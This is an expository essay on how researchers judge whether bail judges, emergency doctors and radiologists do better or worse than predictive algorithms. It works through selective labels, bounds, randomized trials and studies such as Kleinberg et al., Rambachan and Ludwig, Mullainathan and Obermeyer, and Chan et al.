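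The formula is exact only if the defendants on whom judges disagree are, on average, as risky as others with the same record. That is unlikely when judges have relevant information that the algorithm lacks. Chen and colleagues call their own conditions for an exact answer overly strong and derive a range of possible answers for cases where those conditions fail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only a range when the decision-maker sees more than the algorithm.

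The most cautious approach is to report the whole range that the data allow, from 16.25 to 26.25 percent in the example. These worst-case bounds assume nothing about the people in jail, and they are often too wide to be useful. In the mid-Atlantic city, such bounds put the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm anywhere between 0 and 98 percent. The width depends on how many people the human refused and the algorithm would accept, so the bounds are tightest where overrides are rare and matter least.

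In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) let detained people differ from released people with the same recorded facts, but only up to a limit that the researcher has to defend. Suppose the 80 people in the example were at most twice as likely to offend as the 720 with low scores whom the judge released. Then at most 29 of them would have offended, and the algorithm's rate would be at most 19.9 percent, still slightly below the judge's. The two rates would be equal if the people she jailed were about 2.1 times as likely to offend as the people she released with similar scores.

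I think that is the most useful way to present such a result, because a reader who knows the court can judge whether its judges are likely to be that perceptive.

Kleinberg and colleagues impute a risk of offending to people whom even the most lenient judges would jail. They then multiply that risk by larger and larger factors, up to the extreme case in which every one of these people would have offended.

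The last remedy is an experiment that randomly determines whether the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation in each case. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such trials. A court can run one while leaving every decision to the judge.

Suppose each arm of a trial has 1,000 defendants. Without advice, the judge releases 800, of whom 160 offend and 640 do not. With advice, the judge releases 820, of whom 155 offend and 665 do not. Harmful releases fall by 5. Because defendants are randomly assigned, both arms should contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released. With advice, the judge releases 25 more of these people, and so must jail about 25 fewer. The trial can therefore measure the change in both kinds of error, but not the total number of needless detentions.

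This requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision. That would fail if, for example, a judge told a defendant about a bad score and frightened him into coming to court. It also requires that advice in one case not change the judge's decisions in later ones. This is harder to guarantee, because a judge may learn from the scores and apply what they learned to cases without scores.

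Such a trial measures whether advice helps the judge. It can again only put bounds on how much the judge's overrides help or hurt, because the algorithm does not decide alone in either arm, though combining the arms can narrow those bounds. Suppose the algorithm would release 800 people in each arm. In the first arm, 130 of them offended after release, 590 did not, and 80 are unknown. In the second, 120 offended, 620 did not, and 60 are unknown. Because the arms are comparable, at least 130 of any such 800 would offend and at least 620 would not, which leaves 50 in doubt. Ignoring chance differences between the arms, the algorithm's rate therefore lies between 16.25 and 22.5 percent. The judge's rates of 20 percent without advice and 18.9 percent with it both fall inside that range.

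### Goals the outcome leaves out

Even with every outcome known, the judge in the example might defend her overrides, which led to 160 offenders instead of the 150 that the algorithm's choices would have produced. She may have jailed people against the score because they were likely to attack someone, and released in their place people who were likely to miss a hearing about a traffic fine. If a study counted every offense equally, these sensible overrides would look like prediction errors. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias, which arises when the decision-maker has a legitimate goal that the measured outcome leaves out.

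Bail is a good setting for research partly because the law limits judges to narrow goals. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges may consider a fact only if it bears on missed court dates or new arrests, and their instructions specifically rule out other aims, such as punishing a defendant for not admitting guilt. A judge who pursues another aim anyway may still predict risk well. Her overrides would fall short of the legal standard, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that she had misjudged the risk.

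Even under a narrow law, judges may care about some kinds of misconduct more than others. Researchers can repeat the comparison for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, or weight each offense by its estimated social cost. If the algorithm does better on every kind of misconduct, it does better however a judge weights them. Judges may also give up some accuracy to treat groups equally, so researchers can check whether the algorithm gains accuracy by jailing more people from minority groups. These checks work only for goals that researchers can measure in the data.

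*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes another way to evaluate bail decisions: assign a number to the harm of each missed hearing, new crime and detention, and add them up. This makes the value judgment explicit, but someone still has to choose the numbers. Ben-Michael and colleagues face the same choice when they decide how bad needless cash bail is compared with releasing someone who then offends.

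Sentencing is much harder to study than bail because a judge may consider deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the risk of another crime. Kleinberg and colleagues say it would be foolish to claim that an algorithm improves sentencing just because it predicts reoffending better. Angelova and colleagues make the same point about college admissions, where the people deciding may also have several legitimate aims.

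Hiring has this difficulty too. Suppose an employer scores applicants on how long they are likely to stay, and a manager passes over a high scorer for someone who will probably leave sooner but sell more. A study that measures only length of stay would count that as a bad override. Measuring sales as well would help, but the manager may also want someone who trains junior staff or gets on with a difficult team, and few employers record that.

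In medicine, the difficulty of judging an override depends on the decision. Ordering a test is fairly similar to bail, because the result exists only if the doctor orders the test, and finding the disease is a large part of the purpose. But if a patient is too frail for the treatment that would follow, a doctor may reasonably skip a test that would probably be positive. Treatment is less like bail. A jailed defendant cannot miss court, so the researcher needs to work out only what would happen after release. A patient can have a stroke whether treated or not, so the researcher needs to know what would have happened to the same patient in both cases, and how the patient weighs a lower risk of stroke against the side effects.

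## Judges compared with algorithms they never saw

In a 2018 study, Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York City's bail judges with an algorithm that none of those judges had used. They had records of arrests in the city from November 2008 to November 2013. Many arrests never lead to a bail decision, because the police send the person home with a ticket or the court disposes of the case at the first hearing. Excluding those arrests left 758,027 cases in which a judge had to decide. Judges released about 74 percent of the defendants, and 15 percent of those released later missed court.

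New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained the algorithm to predict missed court dates, which they call "crime" for convenience. Their main result, a 25 percent cut in crime, is therefore a 25 percent cut in the number of people who miss court.

The algorithm used gradient-boosted decision trees, a common machine-learning method in the 2010s. A decision tree splits defendants into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and record, including missed court dates. Race was not an input. The AUC was 0.707, within the usual range for pretrial tools. An ordinary regression on the same inputs also beat the judges, but the gain from the trees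 was about 25 percent larger.

The judges could see most of the facts the algorithm used, and they also saw the defendant. A local nonprofit gave them a statistical recommendation based on six items, such as whether the defendant had a phone, a local address or an open case. The study therefore compares a 2010s machine-learning model with judges who already had a simple checklist.

### The riskiest defendants

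Judges and the algorithm largely agreed about low-risk defendants, more than 90 percent of whom judges released, but they disagreed about high-risk ones. The algorithm gave the 1 percent of defendants it rated riskiest an average 62.6 percent chance of missing court, and judges released 48.5 percent of them. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed court and 62.7 percent were arrested again before their cases ended.

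Judges released many people who really were high-risk, but they may still have had useful private information. The algorithm learned from released defendants, so its predictions should fit released defendants fairly well however the judges chose them. The half of this high-risk group that judges jailed may have been riskier still. Judges may also have known the risk and accepted it, if they thought jail was so harsh that only near-certainty that a defendant would miss court could justify it.

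### Whom stricter judges jail

If judges rank defendants by risk as the algorithm does and jail only those above a high threshold, a stricter judge should jail everyone a lenient judge would, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge would release. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by comparing judges who worked in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week. The rota gave these judges comparable caseloads. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency.

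The most lenient group of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. All of the second group's extra detentions could have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third did. The rest came from throughout the range of predicted risk, including people the algorithm rated as quite safe. The same thing happened in the other three groups.

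The stricter judges may have noticed something dangerous about these people that was missing from the records. The researchers tested this with a method called contraction, which starts from the most lenient group's detentions and compares the ones stricter judges added with the ones the algorithm would have added. The second most lenient group detained an extra 6.6 percent of defendants, measured in percentage points, and reduced missed court dates by 9.9 percent. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by raising the detention rate by 2.8 percentage points. On average across the four stricter groups, it needed just under half as many extra detentions as the judges did to match their results.

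Special skill among the lenient judges does not seem to explain this result, because a model fitted to the people they released accurately predicted outcomes for the people each stricter group released. This accuracy is also evidence that the stricter judges were not using private information to detain the more dangerous people among those with similar records. If they had been, the people they released should have been safer than the model predicted.

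Kleinberg and colleagues also used the fact that the same judge releases more people at some times and places than at others. If a judge releases more people because they seem reassuring in ways the records don't show, fewer of them should miss court than the algorithm predicts. The study found no such difference. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge who has simply become more lenient would also release people she had doubts about. If her doubts were well founded, more of those people would miss court than predicted, and the two effects could cancel out.

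### The simulated gains

Out of every 1,000 defendants, judges jailed 264 and released 736, of whom 113 missed court. If a court instead released people strictly in order of the algorithm's predicted risk, starting with the lowest, it could jail the same number and have about 85 miss court. Or it could jail only about 153 people and still have 113 miss court. In the published version of their study, Kleinberg and colleagues put the gains at up to 24.7 percent fewer missed court dates or up to 41.9 percent fewer people in jail. A court could get one of these gains in full or part of both.

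The algorithm also did better than each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads, so a few unusually bad judges do not explain the result.

These figures rely on imputed outcomes for people whom the judges jailed and the algorithm would release. With the jailing rate held constant, though, most of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom the judges released and whose outcomes are on record. A gain remains even under much more pessimistic assumptions about the people whom even the most lenient judges would jail. If those people were twice as likely to miss court as their records suggest, missed court dates would fall by 21.2 percent. If all of them would have missed court, the reduction would still be 14.4 percent. The possible reduction in jailing is more sensitive to these assumptions, falling from about 42 percent to 18.5 percent in that extreme case.

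That is strong evidence that judges' private information about who will miss court does not account for the whole gain. The extreme case still assumes that the other jailed people, whom lenient judges would have released, are as risky as similar people who went free. Comparisons between groups of judges give that assumption some support.

The judges' goals could also explain some of the disagreement. Of the jailed defendants, 22.7 percent faced a violent felony charge, compared with 11.9 percent of those released. But when other recorded facts were equal, the algorithm gave people facing such charges a slightly lower risk of missing court. Judges who worried about violence, whatever the law said, would therefore look bad at predicting attendance.

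Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with the judges on other outcomes the judges might care about, and the algorithm did better on all of them. If it had jailed the same share of defendants as the judges did, it would have cut new arrests by 11 percent and arrests for violent crime by 15 percent. A version trained to predict arrests for murder, rape and robbery would have cut those arrests by 57 percent and missed court dates by 3 percent. The researchers could also hold the racial makeup of the jail population fixed with almost no loss in accuracy.

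Several practical explanations for the algorithm's advantage also failed. Pressure on judges to release risky people when jails were full did not explain it, because the gains barely changed when the algorithm had to match the judges' release rate in each borough and quarter. An algorithm trained on cases up to 2012 worked at least as well on cases from 2013. Judges' mistakes about whether risky defendants could pay bail did not explain the advantage either, because among people released without bail, 59 percent of the riskiest 1 percent missed court.

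The data did not include jobs or family ties, and a judge might hesitate to jail someone with children to look after even if that person was likely to miss court. As indirect evidence against this explanation, Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that gave statistical guidelines to eight of 16 judges. Those judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' did. The researchers argue that judges who were already achieving their goals would have ignored the guidelines. I don't find this persuasive, because Albright found that recommendations in Kentucky probably change decisions by reducing the blame a judge faces, and that could happen even if the judge's original decisions were sensible.

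All the simulated gains assume that judges do exactly what the algorithm recommends. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only a trial could measure the real effect. Judges' overrides might reduce the gain or add to it. There is reason to worry that they would reduce it, because most of the gain at a constant jailing rate comes from jailing risky people whom judges now release, and judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain.

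### The national data

The researchers repeated much of the analysis on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Most of these places ask judges to consider public safety as well as court attendance, so the algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss court or get arrested again. Judges released 61.6 percent of defendants overall and 52.5 percent of the riskiest 1 percent. Of the riskiest people they released, 76.6 percent missed court or faced a new arrest.

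The simulated gains were smaller than in New York but still large. The algorithm could reduce misconduct by 18.8 percent at the same jailing rate, or jail 24.5 percent fewer people without increasing misconduct. It had to match the judges' release rate in each county and year, so it could not improve its results by jailing more people in counties where misconduct was common.

The national data did not include judges' identities, so the researchers could not compare strict judges with lenient ones. These gains therefore depend more heavily on the assumption that jailed and released people with similar records are equally risky. The replication makes it less likely that New York's result was peculiar to the city, but it adds little evidence about judges' private information.

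### A model of the judge

To find out why the judges did worse, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm on the same facts to predict whether a judge would jail the defendant. They did not train it on any information about who missed court. Modeling the decision-maker was also the idea behind the judgmental bootstrapping studies of the 1970s.

In the paper's notation, the judge's estimate of risk is h(x, z), where x is the recorded facts and z is everything else that affects the judge, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's mood. The model approximates the average of h(x, z) over defendants with the same x, so it keeps the judge's usual way of weighing the record and drops the effect of z. Dropping z should make decisions worse if z is mostly useful private information and better if it is mostly noise.

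The researchers again started with the people whom the most lenient judges released and added detentions, this time beginning with the people judges were most likely to jail. The table shows how much each method would reduce missed court dates with the same number of extra detentions.

| Judges, compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra defendants jailed (percentage points) | Reduction by the judges | Reduction by the model of the judges | Reduction by the algorithm predicting missed court dates |
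|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Middle fifth | 9.6 | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Second strictest fifth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

The model of the judges did better than the judges in every group. It achieved between a third and a half of the extra reduction that came from predicting missed court dates directly, so noise seems to be a large part of the problem. The rest of the gap probably comes from how judges usually weigh the record, which the model reproduces. Kleinberg and colleagues think judges give too little weight to facts such as past offenses.

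A model trained on many judges could do well because it averages their opinions, as the pooled judgments of Goldberg's psychologists did. To test this, the researchers built separate models of seven judges with large caseloads. Each model also did better than the stricter groups' actual decisions, so averaging across judges is an unlikely explanation. This differs slightly from Goldberg's test, which compared each psychologist with a model of that same psychologist.

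Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the unrecorded factors "create noise, not signal." That is too strong if it means that judges have no useful private information, because the test measures only the net effect of all these factors.

Suppose a judge departs from her usual pattern 50 times, each time jailing someone she would normally release and releasing someone she would normally jail. In 10 of these swaps she knows something important, such as that a defendant has an operation on the day of the hearing, and they prevent 5 missed court dates. In the other 40 she is reacting to a bad mood or a defendant's slouch, and they cause 12 extra missed court dates. Following a model of her usual pattern would result in 7 fewer missed court dates than her actual decisions, but making only the 10 informed swaps would result in 5 fewer than the model.

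Goldberg's psychologists had the same problem, since their departures from habit contained a little insight but more noise. The New York results also combine many judges, so a few could be perceptive while a larger number respond to irrelevant details. Some of what looks like noise could also be deliberate. For example, a judge might consistently avoid jailing parents of young children on principle, even if being a parent has nothing to do with who misses court.

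In New York, what judges saw beyond the record made their decisions worse, on average, at preventing missed court dates. This result undermines a common defense of overrides, that judges must be improving on the record because they see more than it contains.

### Mistakes that no preference could explain

Comparing all the judges with one algorithm makes it hard to separate prediction mistakes from differences in what judges want. If one judge is willing to take more risks with teenagers and another with people charged with minor offenses, both will seem to rank defendants badly. The economist Ashesh Rambachan argues that Kleinberg and colleagues can infer mistakes from their pooled comparison only if judges have the same preferences, apply them equally to all kinds of defendants and have similar private information.

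Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, uses a stricter definition of a mistake. A judge makes systematic prediction mistakes if her decisions are inconsistent with accurate beliefs about the risk of people with each kind of record, whichever of the allowed preferences she holds and whatever information she has that the researcher cannot see.

Without further assumptions, every judge would pass this test. A judge who jailed only people with low risk scores might dislike them, or all of them might have been certain to miss court. Rambachan therefore requires two assumptions. The researcher must specify which recorded facts, such as race and age, may affect the judge's preferences, and treat all the others as relevant only to risk. The researcher must also limit how risky the jailed people could have been, and can do so when the court assigns judges by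 rota.

The test then works within each group that the judge may treat differently, such as young Black defendants. For these people she should have a single cutoff, the highest risk she will accept. She can use private information to sort people with similar records, but the ones she releases must still average no more than the cutoff and the ones she jails no less. If r(d) is the share of released people in risk band d who miss court, and u(d) is the highest possible share among jailed people in that band, an accurate judge must satisfy

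max r(d) ≤ min u(d).

Suppose a judge releases some of the riskiest people in a group, and 40 percent of them miss court. In a low-risk band, she jails 20 of every 100 people and releases the other 80, of whom 4 miss court. The most lenient judges release 95 of every 100 similar people, and 5 of those miss court. Even if the 5 people they jail would all have missed court, no more than 10 of every 100 people in this band would do so if everyone were released. At most 6 of the 20 people the first judge jailed, or 30 percent, could therefore have missed court. No single risk cutoff can explain why she released people with an average risk of 40 percent and jailed others with an average risk of at most 30 percent, however much she knew about the individuals.

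In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, written for the University of Chicago Crime Lab, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied this test to the same New York arrests. They studied the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had at least 5,000. Between 12 and 14 of the judges failed, depending on which facts the test allowed to affect their preferences. Correcting for false alarms from testing 25 judges at once reduced the number to between 5 and 8. The often-cited finding that at least 20 percent of New York judges make systematic mistakes therefore refers to at least 5 of these 25.

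That is a minimum, because a judge can predict badly and still pass such a lenient test. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 16 of the 25 judges failed. A judge who fails may still have useful private information. She might know a lot about some defendants but misjudge how much a long history of missed court dates matters.

The results depend on the assumption about judges' preferences. If judges are reluctant to jail people with difficult family lives, and such people also miss court more often, the test could count deliberate leniency as a prediction mistake, because court data do not record family circumstances. The decisions date from before New York changed its bail law in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether judges still make the same mistakes.

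The clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest tenths of predicted risk. Every judge passed the test in the middle of the range. Where the estimates were precise enough to tell, the judges who failed treated the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. This fits the earlier finding that judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1 percent.

### Replacing judges only where they err

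Rambachan and Ludwig then simulated using a statistical rule in place of the judges who had failed. They scored the results by assigning one weight to releasing someone who then misses court and another to jailing someone who would have appeared, and they repeated the comparison with different weights. Because it is uncertain whether jailed people would have appeared, they compared the worst results consistent with the data for the judges and for the rule.

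When the rule decided only the cases of the safest and riskiest defendants, it did at least as well as the judges at every weight tested for needless detention. In Rambachan (2022), a longer draft of the 2024 paper, the improvement was as large as 20 percent. When the rule decided every case, it did no better than the judges, or up to 25 percent worse, for a middle range of weights.

One likely reason is that the judges' decisions in the middle of the range are consistent with accurate predictions and useful private information, and a rule based only on the record ignores that information. The other is that comparing worst cases counts against a rule that releases people whose outcomes nobody observed. The 25 percent loss is therefore a possible harm, not a forecast.

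The results for full replacement look less favorable than those of Kleinberg and colleagues, who found a gain even in their most pessimistic case. But the two studies tested different rules. Kleinberg and colleagues ranked people individually and kept the total number in jail the same. Rambachan and Ludwig's rule divided defendants into 40 groups by race, age and predicted risk, and changed how many people it jailed as the costs changed. That rule was fairly crude, which partly explains its failures in the middle of the range.

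Both studies support intervening when a judge is about to release someone with very high predicted risk. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a warning for such cases. Because the warning would only add detentions, the simulation avoids the problem of missing outcomes. With one plausible threshold, and if judges obeyed every warning, the detention rate would rise by 2.9 percentage points and missed court dates would fall by 11.8 percent. Rambachan and Ludwig's results suggest a similar prompt for the safest defendants, whom judges sometimes jail even though nearly everyone like them returns to court.

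## Doctors and recruiters compared with algorithms they never saw

Researchers can observe more outcomes in medicine than in bail, because a patient sent home with an undetected heart attack often falls seriously ill within weeks. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) used such cases in *Diagnosing Physician Error* to check whether emergency doctors test the right people.

The researchers studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large, top-ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They defined a heart attack as a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. A doctor who suspects one can order a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion, or a catheterization, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries to look for the blockage. The cardiologist can then open it with a small metal tube called a stent. Catheterization costs tens of thousands of dollars and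 can cause a stroke or kidney failure. Doctors ordered one of the two tests in 2.9 percent of visits, and 14.6 percent of the tested patients went on to have a stent or heart surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

The algorithm, a machine-learning model from the 2010s, combined boosted decision trees with a regression. It used 16,405 facts available at the start of the visit, including past diagnoses, laboratory results and the main symptom the triage nurse wrote down. The researchers trained it on tested patients to predict a positive result, then checked it on patients they had left out of the training.

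### Too many tests and too few

Among tested patients, the share with a positive result ranged from 1 percent in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk to 55 percent in the tenth with the highest. All these patients had the test, so no outcomes are missing. The tests cost an average of $89,714 for each year of life saved, which looks like good value, but about $1.35 million in the lowest-risk fifth of patients. Using a common limit of $150,000 per year of life, Mullainathan and Obermeyer concluded that doctors should have skipped 62 percent of the tests.

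Those wasted tests don't prove that doctors misjudged the risk, because a doctor who earns money from each test has a reason to order too many. The researchers' model of the decision shows how to tell the two apart. In simplified form, let b be the patient's true risk, h the doctor's estimate of it, c the risk at which a test becomes worthwhile, and v the amount by which the doctor's own gain from testing lowers that cutoff. The doctor orders a test if

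h > c − v.

A doctor who estimates risk correctly may test some patients whose risk is too low to justify the test, but will never fail to test a patient whose risk is high enough. Finding both wasted tests and missed tests therefore points to errors in how doctors estimate risk.

It is harder to show that doctors failed to test patients who needed it. Doctors tested only 38 percent of the patients in the highest-risk group, but they may have had good reasons not to test the others. If the algorithm's predictions were right for the untested high-risk patients, testing them would have produced 2,738 more positive results in a sample where doctors had found 266. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider that implausible. For some patients, they also had electrocardiograms, quick recordings of the heart's electrical activity that doctors had seen but that were not included in the algorithm's data.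 Adding them lowered the predicted risk for 97.5 percent of these patients, and for every one of the highest-risk patients without a test.

So these doctors had useful private information and used it. An analysis that imputed the missing test results would have counted much of their skill as error.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted the deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and later diagnoses of heart damage among untested patients over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines treat a 2 percent risk of such events as high enough to consider testing. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1 percent, but it was 15.6 percent in the highest-risk group and 6.8 percent in the next. These two groups made up less than 1 percent of untested patients. If doctors had skipped the tests because they knew something reassuring about these patients, far fewer of them should have come to harm.

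Doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem in these patients. If they had recognized the danger but thought the patients too frail for treatment, they would still have ordered an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless and helps them choose medicines. When the researchers excluded everyone who had received one, 4.3 percent of the remaining highest-risk patients had a serious event within 30 days.

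The most direct evidence comes from differences between shifts. The triage team on duty when a patient arrives influences whether the patient gets a test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who came at similar times of the day, week and year, but on shifts with different testing rates. The patients' recorded characteristics were nearly the same across shifts. This comparison avoids the problem of selective labels because Mullainathan and Obermeyer tracked the later health of all patients, tested or not, and so did not have to guess what the missing tests would have found.

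On average, patients did no better on shifts with more testing. But among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, those who arrived on the shifts with the most testing were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the shifts with the least, a reduction of about a third.

The direction of that result is easier to believe than its size. In one of the study's examples, a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9 percent chance of being tested on the highest-testing tenth of shifts and a 16.8 percent chance on the lowest. That difference is about three extra tests per 100 patients, too few to plausibly prevent 2.5 deaths. In another estimate, which sorts shifts into quarters, the testing rates for high-risk patients were 32.3 percent in the highest quarter and 5.8 percent in the lowest, which would mean about one life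 saved for every ten extra tests. That is still a large benefit for a treatment that the researchers elsewhere assume reduces the harm from a blockage by a quarter.

The number of missing tests is also very uncertain, with estimates ranging from 15.6 to 99.5 percent of the number of tests doctors ordered. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found both kinds of error again in a national sample of 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients, although those insurance records contain less medical detail and no information about shifts.

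### What doctors overweight

To find out where the doctors went wrong, the researchers built regressions with increasing numbers of variables. The regression that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted who had a blockage used 224. Doctors weighted the 49 variables fairly sensibly but seemed to neglect many others that each mattered only a little. Dawes and his colleagues had blamed experts for making their judgments too complicated, but these doctors' judgments were too simple, perhaps because modern methods can use many weak predictors that older formulas could not.

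Chest pain was the clearest exception to the sensible weighting. It raises the risk of a blockage, but patients who reported it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk. Doctors generally gave too much weight to typical heart attack symptoms, including shortness of breath, and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. Nearly all the high-risk patients they left untested had symptoms that made their risk look lower than it was.

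Some of this could be skill that the data don't capture. The algorithm used only the main symptom the nurse recorded, but the doctor could ask what kind of chest pain it was and when it started. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call their evidence on the causes suggestive, which seems right.

Their data also show that when doctors tested less, they tested fewer of the riskiest patients as well as fewer of the safest. On the quarter of shifts with the most testing, doctors tested 3.0 percent of the safest patients and 32.3 percent of the riskiest. On the quarter with the least testing, those rates were 0.4 percent and 5.8 percent. A hospital that rewarded doctors for ordering fewer tests would probably lose many valuable tests along with the wasted ones.

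### Caution and skill among radiologists

When doctors decide similar cases differently, hospitals often respond by setting a common standard. That makes sense if the doctors are equally good at reading the evidence and differ only in how cautious they are. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) tested that assumption on radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia. The study compared radiologists with one another rather than with an algorithm, but its results matter for any study that compares an algorithm with the average doctor.

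The data, from 1999 to 2015, cover about 4.7 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists in emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. X-rays generally went to whichever radiologist was on call, so assignment was quasi-random. Unlike in heart testing, the missing outcomes are those of treated patients, because once a doctor gives antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether the patient really had pneumonia. If the radiologist misses a case, however, the patient is likely to come back sicker. Chan and colleagues counted a case as missed if a patient without an initial diagnosis received one within the next ten days.

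A radiologist at the 10th percentile diagnosed 8.9 percent of patients with pneumonia, and one at the 90th percentile diagnosed 12.3 percent. Suppose each reads 1,000 comparable X-rays and they differ only in caution. The more cautious one diagnoses the same 89 patients as the other, plus 34 more. She must then miss no more cases than the other radiologist, and at most 34 fewer. In symbols, if P is a radiologist's diagnosis rate and M the share of patients whose pneumonia the radiologist misses, any two equally skilled radiologists must satisfy

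−1 ≤ (M₁ − M₂)/(P₁ − P₂) ≤ 0.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients as ill also missed more cases. Differences in caution can't explain this, because a more cautious radiologist would diagnose more patients and miss fewer cases. Some radiologists must therefore be worse than others at telling which patients are ill.

To measure how much radiologists differ in skill, the researchers fitted a model in which each radiologist receives an imperfect signal about the patient and diagnoses everyone whose signal exceeds a chosen cutoff. The signal's correlation with the patient's true condition was 0.76 for a radiologist at the 10th percentile of skill and 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists acted as if missing a case was 6.7 times as bad as making an unnecessary diagnosis. This ratio was 5.6 at the 10th percentile and 7.9 at the 90th. Differences in skill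 explained 39 percent of the variation in diagnoses and 78 percent of the variation in missed cases. These shares depend on the model's assumptions, unlike the finding that radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more.

A less skilled radiologist may be right to diagnose more people than an expert does. In an invented example, 100 X-rays look ambiguous and 20 of the patients have pneumonia. Each unnecessary diagnosis counts as 1 unit of harm and each missed case as 6.7. An expert who can pick out the 20 causes no harm. A weaker radiologist who cannot tell the patients apart does best by diagnosing all 100, which causes 80 units of harm. If the hospital orders her to diagnose 20 percent, as the expert does, her decisions get worse. On average she will catch 4 cases, miss 16 and wrongly diagnose 16 healthy people, causing about 123 units of harm.

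The researchers' simulations led to the same conclusion for real radiologists. Making diagnosis rates uniform could reduce welfare, whereas improving accuracy could produce much larger gains. Older radiologists and those who read more chest X-rays were more skilled. The more skilled radiologists also spent more time on their reports and wrote less, so some of the difference may be due to effort. Because skill varies, an algorithm could greatly help the weakest radiologists and still be worse than the best, which a comparison based on averages would hide.

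A standard way of using quasi-random assignment assumes equal skill, so differences in skill also undermine it. Applied to these X-rays, it would imply that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients *more* likely to return with pneumonia.

### A test for hidden expertise

The electrocardiograms showed that heart doctors had useful information the algorithm lacked, but researchers can rarely see what the doctor saw. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed a test that works without that information. They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018.

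Emergency doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points table published in 2000 that combines nine facts, such as pulse, blood pressure and liver disease, into a score from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as a mistake if the patient died or came back to the hospital within 30 days.

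| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Serious cases admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score, admitting everyone above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score, admitting everyone above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score, admitting everyone above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score made more correct decisions than the doctors at the guideline cutoff of 1, and many more at a cutoff of 7. Much of this advantage comes from admitting fewer people. The doctors admitted 86 percent of patients, which lies between the score's rates at cutoffs of 0 and 1. A straight line between those two rows gives the score about 55 percent correct decisions at an 86 percent admission rate, which is about the same as the doctors. At a cutoff of 7, the score would send home more than a quarter of the serious cases, which few doctors would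 accept.

To test for hidden expertise, the researchers pair patients who look identical, or as nearly identical as possible, on the nine facts in the score. They toss a coin for each pair, and if it lands heads, they swap the doctors' two decisions. A patient who was admitted now counts as sent home, and the other way round. They then count the wrong decisions in the shuffled data and repeat the process 1,000 times.

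If the doctors know nothing useful beyond the nine facts, swapping their decisions between identical patients should make no difference on average. The test result is

τ = (number of shuffled datasets with fewer errors than the real one) / (number of shuffled datasets),

with ties settled by a coin toss. A very small τ means that the doctors' real decisions fit the outcomes better than chance would allow.

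With 1,000 pairs of identical patients, τ was below 0.001. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair can change the number of errors only if the doctors treated the two patients differently and the patients had different outcomes, which was true of just 44 pairs. In 42 of those, the doctors admitted the patient who turned out to be a serious case and sent the other home. They did the reverse in 2, whereas chance would give about 22.

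One weakness is that admission may itself affect the outcome. A patient in a hospital bed is easier to operate on than one at home, so an admitted patient might count as a serious case partly because of the admission. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is small because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, decides on the procedure, and because they count patients who return. Both points help, but a patient whose bleeding stopped at home might still have had a procedure if admitted. Some of the 42 pairs could reflect this.

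A doctor can pass this test and still be less accurate overall than the score. For example, she might always ask about blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous and are not among the nine facts, but badly misjudge what a low blood pressure means. Both patients in a pair have the same blood pressure, so she misjudges them in the same way, and swapping her decisions cannot reveal the mistake. The swaps do reveal that she admits the patient on blood thinners, so she passes however many errors she makes with the facts the score also uses.

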